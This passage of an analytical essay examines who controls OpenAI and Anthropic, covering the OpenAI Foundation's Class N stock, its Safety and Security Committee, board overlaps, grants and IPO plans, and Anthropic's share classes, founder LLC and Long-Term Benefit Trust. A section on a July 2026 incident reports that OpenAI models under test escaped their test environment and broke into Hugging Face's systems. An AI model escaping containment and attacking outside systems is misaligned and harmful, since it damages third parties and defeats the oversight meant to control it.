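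Investors put in $122 billion in March 2026 even though the nonprofit still appoints the directors. This suggests the caps had discouraged them more than the nonprofit's control did, although higher caps might have satisfied them. Anthropic, meanwhile, was selling shares without a limit on returns, so an investor choosing between the two companies would have wanted a discount to accept OpenAI's caps. That is a better reason for removing the caps than the one Altman gave.

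## How the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI

In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation lost its claim to profits above the caps but kept the power to choose the directors of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a statement by Delaware's attorney general set out that power and its limits. The Delaware terms appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). These restructuring agreements contain 20 commitments, largely the same in both states.

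### The Class N stock

The Foundation holds OpenAI's Class N common stock, which is unrelated to Anthropic's Class N stock. As long as the Foundation keeps these shares, its board alone appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them by its own vote.

Investors have some power to remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which draws on the company's charter, a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove a director, but shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The company appears to have nine directors, so the limit would be three a year. Investors could therefore remove some directors they thought too cautious, but the Foundation would choose the replacements.

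The Class N stock also comes with a list of vetoes. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its corporate governance guidelines
- change the mission in its charter
- sell the company or a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other stock that votes in the election of directors, with some exceptions for an existing class
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N stock

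The Foundation alone can therefore block a sale of OpenAI. Only its board can decide to give up the Class N stock. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights.

Dismissing the chief executive is harder than it was in 2023. Bylaws from October 2025 require two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors to vote for his removal, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which reported an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Sam Altman is the only employee on the board, so removing him would take the votes of six of the other eight directors, and any three could block it.

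The Foundation could get around this rule by first replacing the directors who refused. But if the Foundation's board decides by ordinary majority, that would take the votes of six of its 11 members. Nine of the 11 are also directors of the company, so even if the other two wanted to remove Altman, they would need four of those nine to join them.

### The equity stake

The Foundation also owns ordinary stock, which gives it a share of OpenAI's value. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts this stake at 26 percent, the figure from October 2025. OpenAI has issued many new shares since then and has not announced an updated figure, but its funding round of March 2026 allows a rough estimate. Investors committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which includes the new money:

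26% × (852 − 122) ÷ 852 ≈ 22%

The Foundation's actual stake may be slightly higher. According to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*, $35 billion of Amazon's commitment depends on future conditions. Without that money, the estimate is 23 percent. Microsoft's stake fell from about 27 to 24 percent by September, which also suggests about 23 percent for the Foundation, although Microsoft bought some shares in the round.

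The Foundation's right to appoint directors comes from its Class N stock, so its falling percentage stake does not weaken that right. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in their commentary, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still control the board. It would then have even less money at risk than Ms. Ode, who picked all the directors of the invented company Larkspur with 5 percent of the shares.

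Selling ordinary shares would reduce the Foundation's control in one way, by leaving it fewer votes to cast against the removal of a director. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation holds 26 percent, removal needs the support of 90 percent of the other shares (0.667 ÷ 0.74). That figure would fall to 85 percent if the Foundation held 22 percent, and to 67 percent if it sold all its ordinary shares.

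The Foundation's shares give it a large financial interest in releasing models early, and its warrant, the right to extra shares if the share price rises tenfold, strengthens that interest. Not For Private Gain warns that this rewards speed and could bias decisions about releases. OpenAI presents the same financial link as an advantage, because the Foundation will have more to give away if the company grows. Both points are correct, but the warrant rewards risk more than the shares do, since it pays nothing if the price rises only ninefold.

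The Foundation's stake could shrink further under a proposal OpenAI made to the Trump administration, in which leading AI developers would each give the government 5 percent of their shares (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*). If OpenAI issued new shares for this, the Foundation's stake would fall by about one percentage point. If the Foundation gave up its own shares instead, its stake would fall by five percentage points and the other investors would lose nothing. Not For Private Gain complained in September that OpenAI had not explained which option it intended.

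### The rule that only the mission counts

On safety and security, OpenAI's charter replaces the usual balancing of interests with a requirement that directors consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests or anything else. In the earlier example of a board that could make a model safer by giving up $2 billion in profit, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the $2 billion.

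The agreements don't define "safety and security issues." Releasing a dangerous model clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether the rule covers a decision to expand quickly or to move chips from safety research to paying customers. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where the company's commercial interests may also conflict with the mission.

Directors could also take money into account by treating it as a means to the mission. They could argue, for example, that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and that it can do so only by selling its models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a related argument in a memo to employees in December 2026. According to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*, he wrote that revenue helps pay for the research and computing that make AI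 cheaper and more widely available. Brockman was discussing business priorities, but a director could apply the same reasoning to a safety decision.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation exercises its most direct power over OpenAI's models through its Safety and Security Committee. The committee oversees the company's safety practices in developing and releasing models. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

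The chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board, but may attend all meetings of that board and its committees and receives the information that the company's directors get. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, has been chair since before the restructuring.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the usual process under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee acts as a check on that decision.

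The extent of the committee's authority is uncertain because OpenAI has not published the documents that define it. The restructuring agreements refer to a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on September 15, 2024, and to a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had to give the contract to California's attorney general, who must also receive advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

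The agreements mention the power to halt a release but not the power to pause training. The approval right may be broad enough to cover training, since the committee oversees development as well as release. However, the agreements describe the committee's remedies as going "up to and including" a halt to releases, so a lawyer for the company could argue that a halt is the strongest remedy available.

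The best evidence of how the committee works is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," he said. He testified that the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The two formal delays Kolter described are some evidence that it has, but in the testimony that Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes, he did not identify the models, the dates or how long the delays lasted. A company that agrees to every request may respect its overseers, or they may ask only for things it can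 easily accept. A harder test of the committee's power will come when it wants to stop a release that Altman considers essential.

### The committee and the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had noticed suspicious activity in June but advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.

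It is not known whether the committee had any part in that decision. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain models, or whether it had reviewed the conditions of the test. OpenAI has said only that the committee is overseeing the investigation. The committee could not have prevented the damage by halting a release, because the damage happened before any release. It would have had to use its authority over development practices, which would have required knowing about the problem.

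The incident also exposed weaknesses in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI last updated in April 2025. By September 2026 the policy still did not mention that the committee belonged to a separate nonprofit or that it could require safeguards. Not For Private Gain criticized OpenAI for working out protections for its next model, Astra, only when it needed them. OpenAI had announced in August that it would strengthen its safeguards, update the framework and slow its training in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. Public accounts describe the pause as the company's decision and do not show that the committee ordered it or approved the restart.

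On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing practices. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant and alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models "without proper oversight." According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had published a technical report and a separate independent one, had strengthened safeguards across its research systems, and was being singled out for a problem that every major AI lab had found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

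On the same day, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring on its premises. Their findings could give the committee information that doesn't depend on OpenAI's managers. The assessors can't stop a release, so the committee would still have to act on what they found.

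*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the company's first year under the agreements, describes a longer decline in safety. It counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years, including the Preparedness team shortly before the July incident. OpenAI's general answer, which Brockman repeated in his December memo, is that it will build safety and security into everything it does, but that doesn't explain who took over the teams' work.

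The *Report Card* also makes a weaker charge, that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission. The nonprofit did drop the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax form for 2024, as Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* describes. But the legally important mission is the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the California memorandum left in place. Not For Private Gain, a critic of the restructuring, judged OpenAI compliant on this point.

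### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation has 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board on September 9, 2026. Christiano may attend meetings of the company's board but cannot vote.

Most members of the Foundation's board also sit on the company's board, so they are judging themselves when they oversee it. As Foundation directors they owe their duties to the mission, but as company directors they owe them partly to shareholders. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement offers more protection than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but that for directors in both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

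To manage this conflict, the restructuring agreements require directors who serve on both boards to attend yearly training about their separate duties, taught by outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer. The agreements also required that by late October 2026 the Foundation have a second director, besides Kolter, who did not serve on the company's board.

The *Report Card* calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum and complains that it came at the last minute, but the appointment met the requirement about six weeks early. His background in AI safety also suits the Foundation's oversight role better than many other possible candidates' would have. The *Report Card* is right about the numbers, though, because two directors cannot outvote nine. In July, OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a financial company that uses OpenAI's products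 and that OpenAI features on its website.

Other directors have business ties too. The *Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the California agreement. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all personally owned shares in Cerebras. Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion in total. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI.

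OpenAI considers some directors with such ties independent. The agreements require most of the company's directors to be independent, but they let the company's board decide which relationships could compromise a director's judgment. When the restructuring was announced, the news organization CalMatters asked OpenAI what would protect the Foundation's independence, and the company did not reply, according to LAist.

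Not For Private Gain concludes from the overlap that if most Foundation directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Class N stock does little for the mission and mostly protects the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special powers for the nonprofit partly to fend off a takeover bid by Musk. The stock can both serve the mission and protect the directors. Which matters more depends on whether the nine directors would ever act against the company's interests, and the only public examples of that are the committee's two delays.

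### Who works for the Foundation

A few part-time directors can't follow everything at a company with thousands of employees. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone overseeing the company full time. The Foundation also did not yet have a chief executive.

Taylor testified at the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety," and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization. This accurately describes where the researchers work, but it is hard to reconcile with the agreements, which give a committee of the nonprofit the final say on safety.

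The Foundation could fix the problem itself. Under the California memorandum, the company must provide the staff, technology and other help that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, so the company can't lawfully deny the committee resources if the board insists. The more likely obstacle is that the board, most of whose members are also directors of the company, has not asked for much.

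Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported in March that Jacob Trefethen, formerly of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, would lead the Foundation's charitable work on diseases. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, would lead its program on AI resilience, which includes making models safer and preparing for biological threats. These programs may well reduce the dangers of AI, but running them is different from overseeing OpenAI's own decisions.

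### The Foundation's money

The restructuring made the Foundation the largest American charity by assets. It began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with about $167 billion, according to its tax filing, which The New York Times obtained. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the details:

| Asset, December 31, 2025 | Estimated value |
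|---|---|
| Stock in OpenAI | $140.2 billion |
| Rights to receive further OpenAI shares | $26.8 billion |
| **Total** | **about $167 billion** |

The Foundation's total wealth has almost certainly grown. At the March valuation of $852 billion, a 22 percent stake was worth about $190 billion, not counting the rights to further shares. Nearly all of this wealth is in one company, so it could shrink just as quickly.

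The nonprofit's grants grew from about $7.6 million in 2024 to $41 million in 2025, when they went to more than 200 organizations. In March 2026 Taylor promised at least $1 billion for the year. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The Foundation has also pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience, with no public deadline.

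Not For Private Gain argues that the OpenAI Foundation is spending too slowly. One billion dollars is 0.6 percent of the Foundation's $167 billion in assets. American law requires private foundations to spend about 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion, but the rule does not cover the OpenAI Foundation because it is a public charity. Delay is harder to justify if OpenAI has AGI internally by the end of 2026, as Altman has said he expects.

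The Foundation answers by pointing to the growth in its grants. It approved about 24 times as much in eight months of 2026 as in all of 2025. A new organization probably can't spend billions well without experienced staff, and the Foundation would have to sell shares in a private company to pay for much larger grants. These are fair reasons for a slow first year, but they become weaker with time.

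Another complaint is that the Foundation may pay for things the company should fund. In June it became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed company money to it. OpenAI describes adapting to AI's economic effects as one of the Foundation's charitable aims, so the grant fits the Foundation's program, but the company gains goodwill without paying for it.

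### The missing annual report

The agreements require the company to publish a report at least once a year showing its progress toward the mission, which is more than Delaware law requires of public benefit corporations.

Not For Private Gain found no report by September 2026, and none appears to have come out by early December. The memorandum sets no date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue that it still has time, but the natural reading is that the report was due by late October, within a year of the restructuring. OpenAI has not publicly explained the delay. Its technical report on the July incident covers one failure in detail but does not replace an account of the whole year.

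Outsiders therefore have to work out for themselves how well OpenAI has kept its promises. Not For Private Gain reviewed all 20 commitments in September and judged the company compliant with five and "presumably" compliant with eight more, though "presumably" often meant that it had found no evidence either way. The coalition called three others "potentially noncompliant": the rule that only the mission may be considered in safety decisions, the provision of resources to the Foundation, and the independence of the company's directors. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due, and Christiano's appointment has since settled one of them.

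A useful report would cover when and why the committee delayed a model, what staff it has, and what it knew before the July incident. It could also explain a promise in OpenAI's charter of principles, which the agreements require the company to publish. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain doubts that it is legally binding unless it is added there. OpenAI has said little about when the promise would apply.

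### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI filed a confidential draft prospectus on June 8, 2026, according to *Die größten Börsengänge 2027*, a German overview of expected listings. Altman said in September that the company would not list that year, and the Financial Times reported on December 1 that OpenAI now planned to list in the first half of 2027. OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), it had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

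A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Class N powers last as long as the Foundation holds the stock, and the California memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. But companies often rewrite their charters before they list, and the Foundation's board could consent to weaker rights after giving 21 days' notice. Not For Private Gain has called on OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive a listing, which OpenAI has not publicly done.

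The prospectus should settle some of the open questions, including how large the Foundation's stake is now. Bracy and Aguilar belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organizations that has asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to delay the listing until OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks. They argue that investors may not realize that a charity controls the company and must put its mission before the share price. The disclosures would help the public as well as investors, because they would show what the committee can do.

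OpenAI would probably also count as a "controlled company," the stock exchanges' term for one in which a single holder elects most of the directors. Such companies can skip some rules on board independence. The restructuring agreements would still require OpenAI to have a majority of independent directors, although its board would decide who qualified.

Public shareholders would add to the financial pressure on directors. In his December memo, Brockman warned employees to expect more scrutiny as a public company and named revenue as the most important business measure. He also told them to resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission." Shareholders who disagreed with the board could sell their shares, sue over how it balanced their interests, or try to gather a two-thirds vote to remove directors, but they could not take over the board while the Foundation kept its Class N stock.

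A listing would also make it much easier for the Foundation to sell its ordinary shares. Selling them would let it make larger grants and depend less on OpenAI's success, while still appointing every director.

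## How Anthropic's trust, founders and shareholders divide control

An independent trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, and the company's seven co-founders control most other shareholder votes. Anthropic has no parent like the OpenAI Foundation. Public investors gained a small share of control on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq.

Anthropic sold 956.35 million new shares at $83 each, and its co-founders sold another 23.65 million, for a total of $81.34 billion, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The shares closed their first day up 17 percent, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported. That implies about 18 billion shares, so buyers in the offering bought a little over 5 percent of the company.

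### The five share classes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the American public, describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
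| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most directors, but has no general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |

The general vote covers most of what shareholders decide, including mergers, shareholder proposals and the election of directors outside the trust's control.

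Anthropic has also given shares of Class N, the partners' class, to its own Public Benefit Fund. The fund received 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The shares were worth $70 billion at the offering price, but they don't give the fund a say in who runs Anthropic.

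Anthropic announced its confidential filing in June 2026, and the first draft left control with the trust. A later draft gave the founders a share of control by adding Class F, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of the seven drafts. The lawyer advises founders to set up such control before their company sells its first public share. Cloudflare's founders tried to add it seven years after their company listed and ended up in a Delaware court.

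### How four founders can decide a vote

The founders needed a special share because they own little of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at about 2 percent. The seven founders together own about 10 percent, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity.

Many technology companies keep founders in control by giving their shares extra votes. With 10 percent of the shares, Anthropic's founders would need more than nine votes per share for a majority. After giving away 80 percent of their equity, they would have 2 percent and need more than 49 votes per share. Class F avoids this problem because its 50.1 percent doesn't depend on how many other shares the founders own or how many new shares Anthropic issues.

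Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Daniela, who is Dario's sister, is Anthropic's president and chairs the board. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, but he is not a member, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

Each member has one vote on how Founder LLC votes its share, so any four can usually decide and Dario Amodei can't direct the share alone. Some decisions need more than a simple majority, according to Libnanews' *Antropico*, an Italian-language account of the final prospectus.

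If four founders oppose a shareholder proposal that the other three and every outside investor support, Founder LLC casts its 50.1 percent of the vote against it, and the proposal fails. The three dissenting founders can vote their own Class A shares in favor, but all Class A shares together carry only 49.9 percent.

Public investors can decide a vote only if the founders fail to agree. If no position has a majority within Founder LLC, perhaps because one member abstains and the others split three to three, Class F generally follows the Class A vote. Should 60 percent of the Class A votes support a proposal, Class F would cast 60 percent of its votes for it too:

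(60% × 49.9) + (60% × 50.1) = 60%

The founders have somewhat more than 50.1 percent of the vote when they all agree, because they also own Class A stock. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, or about 1.7 billion in total. These figures include some stock options and unvested shares, as well as shares that Dario Amodei votes for two charities (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If all 18 billion of the company's shares were Class A, the founders' holdings would add almost 5 percentage points to their 50.1 percent. Their actual total is higher because some of those 18 billion are the partners' Class N shares, which don't vote.

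### The trust and its trustees

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to help its board balance profit against the company's public benefit purpose. At first the trust elected one of five directors, and Anthropic planned to raise that to three, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman later that year, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen there. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it could not. Anthropic stressed that the trust could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it designed the trust, told TheWrap that a similar crisis was possible. She seems right, because the trust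 chooses directors and the directors can dismiss the chief executive.

The trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to a statement by Anthropic quoted by loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Four seats had trustees in late October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was previously a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
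- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October.

AI safety is one of the areas of expertise Anthropic wants on the trust, but none of the four trustees is best known for it. thezvi considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Paul Christiano, an early trustee, had a background in AI safety and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

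Anthropic must notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as handing over a sufficiently capable model or transferring a majority of the company's shares. This would give trustees time to raise an objection with the directors they elected, or to replace those directors, before the company acted. The trust can also advise the company.

The trust may also have limits that outsiders can't see. In early October neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public. loops thinks the voting agreement might require the trust to choose directors in particular ways, although there is no direct evidence that it does.

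### Three directors or four

According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors directly and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. thezvi's reading of the prospectus also treats one of the trust's seats as an exception. The most common description of the board, that the trust elects four of the seven directors, leaves out the condition on the seventh seat.

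Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules normally bar a company's president from that committee, but the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company," which is exempt from that rule, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

Before the listing, loops reported, the trust had elected three current directors: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred stock, which private investors usually buy, had elected Yasmin Razavi.

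The listing gave the founders more power over the board. The general vote now decides all three shareholder-elected seats, so four founders can fill them, and the earlier investors no longer have a seat of their own.

If the trustees wanted a new chief executive and the founders wanted to keep Amodei, each side could fill its three board seats with people who agreed with it, and the seventh director would decide. If the seventh seat were empty, a three-to-three vote would leave Amodei in place. Under the October charter, the chief executive could break ties, but not when he had a conflict of interest, as he would here.

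The trust can fill an empty seventh seat only with a candidate the nominating committee accepts, and a committee that favored Amodei could keep refusing. But once the seventh director is in office, the founders can't simply remove that person for siding with the trust. The trust also needs the committee's consent to remove the director, which gives the director some independence from both the founders and the trust.

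NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes that, under the powers in the prospectus, the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly and can't be sure of doing so indirectly. The trust's power to elect three directors without anyone else's consent is still valuable, because those directors can question executives, see internal information and block a proposal if one other director joins them.

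The board also has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust. Unlike OpenAI's equivalent, it is part of the company's own board.

### Which body decides what

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Three of the trust's director seats | The trust |
| The seventh director | The trust nominates, and the nominating committee must consent |
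| The other three directors | Class F and Class A, so usually any four founders |
| Shareholder proposals | Class F and Class A, so usually any four founders |
| Selling the company through a merger | The board first, then Class F and Class A |
| Hiring and dismissing the chief executive | The board |
| Releasing a model or pausing training | Executives, unless the board intervenes |
| Overruling the trust | Founders and employees together, by one reading of the prospectus |

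Directors elected by the trust could refuse to propose a merger if the seventh director joined them, and the founders could vote down a merger the board had approved. Anthropic warned investors that its structure could make an unwanted takeover harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

The prospectus is less clear about who makes decisions about dangerous models. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement to leave them to the board. The board could still overrule the executives, but only if it knew there was a decision to make.

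### Overruling the trust

In October, Anthropic's charter had no provision that let shareholders override the trust. The trust's share could become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several share classes approved. From this, loops inferred that any way to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement.

Earlier reporting put the threshold for overriding the trust at 85 percent of shareholder votes. If that rule still applied and Class F counted toward it, the founders would need a further 34.9 percentage points from the Class A shares:

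34.9 ÷ 49.9 ≈ 70% of the Class A vote

The founders own some of those shares, but they would still need many outside investors to agree with them.

thezvi's reading of the prospectus is different. He concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust together. He doesn't mention a need for outside investors' support, so this may be a much easier override to use. Employees would probably take part through Class E, the class that votes only on special matters. The exact majority required remains unclear, as does whether the override lets founders and employees reverse a single decision, replace the trust's directors or abolish the trust altogether.

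Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity. This gives more influence to people who have given up some of their financial interest in Anthropic. It also probably favors early employees, who typically receive more stock and may be more loyal to the founders.

If thezvi is right, employees decide how much power the trust has in a serious conflict. If the trust's directors and the seventh director dismissed Dario Amodei, the founders could not overrule the trust alone, but they could with enough employees' support. Unlike OpenAI's employees in 2023, Anthropic's could vote as well as threaten to leave.

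### When the founders leave

Class F has no fixed expiry date. While it exists, the founders who remain in Founder LLC keep all 50.1 percent of the vote. Three members could decide how to cast it if five remained, or two if three remained.

Sources disagree about when this power ends. Lichtenberg, writing about the October filing, reported that Class F goes away once fewer than three founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days. Libnanews, describing the final prospectus, reported that the process begins when the number of eligible founders falls to three for 90 consecutive days. After another 450 days, Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. Anthropic may have changed the rule between the two documents, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

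If Libnanews is right, Class F would end about a year and a half after the number of remaining founders fell to three. Other events, including the breakup of Founder LLC, could also end it.

Class A shareholders would then decide general questions and elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. They could not replace those directors quickly, because the board would divide into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. If the three shareholder-elected seats were in different groups, shareholders would need three annual meetings to replace all three directors at regular elections.

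The trust would keep its share and become more powerful, because the founders would no longer have a majority of the general vote and the employees would lose their special votes when Class E expires together with Class F. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, but he also expects the founders to stay in control until well after the date by which Anthropic anticipates extremely advanced AI. If he is right about both, the trust will be strongest only after the decisions it was created for have been made.

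Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share ceasing to exist or passing to someone who does not support its mission. The Standard reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Those provisions leave the directors plenty of discretion, so they would be a weak replacement for an independent trust.

### The February 2026 change on pausing

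Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the risks of increasingly capable models. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safety measures.

thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its premises by itself, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. The case for this position is that a careful developer that stops alone may simply fall behind less careful ones. The case against it is that every developer can use the same reasoning, so none of them stops. Anthropic's old commitment was also one of the few that outsiders could have checked against its behavior.

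It is unclear how the trust responded to the change. It has no known power to veto company policy, but it could have advised against the change, asked its directors to oppose it, or used its strongest power and replaced them afterward. Kreps is the only trust-elected director known to have left since then, and loops presumes that he left because of a conflict of interest. So there is no sign that the trust replaced a director over the change, though the trustees may have supported the new policy or won changes to it in private.

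The trust's involvement matters because Anthropic gave up a demanding safety promise without any obvious obstacle. If the trustees agreed that the promise had become unworkable, their silence is little evidence of how much power they have. If they disagreed and could do nothing, the trust is weaker than its power to elect directors suggests. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing the trustees' advice.

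### Objections and replies

Anthropic warned public shareholders that they generally can't affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote." The structure could also lead to decisions that lower the value of their shares, according to the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

But the buyers knew these terms and could refuse them. Founder control is also common in the industry. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose data Lichtenberg cites. Ritter found that since 1980, technology companies with such structures had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class had trailed by 2.4 points. These figures suggest that investors have seldom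 lost much by having little say, but they don't show that founder control caused the higher returns, because founders of the most promising companies can demand better terms.

A more serious objection is that the trustees may not be independent. The founders helped select the first trustees, and those trustees chose their successors. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals," but he also thought the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission. New trustees such as Bernanke have reputations that don't depend on Anthropic, which should make it easier for them to disagree with its managers. But trustees who want a second term need the other trustees' votes, so a group that prefers to avoid conflict could keep choosing members who do too.

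The trust may also be too weak to use its independence. Stavros Gadinis, the law professor who discussed the Twitter sale, thinks it can hold Anthropic accountable on matters such as AI safety only up to a point. The override and the conditions on the seventh director support his view. The trust left one of its board seats empty for at least four months in 2026, while Anthropic was preparing the largest stock market listing on record.

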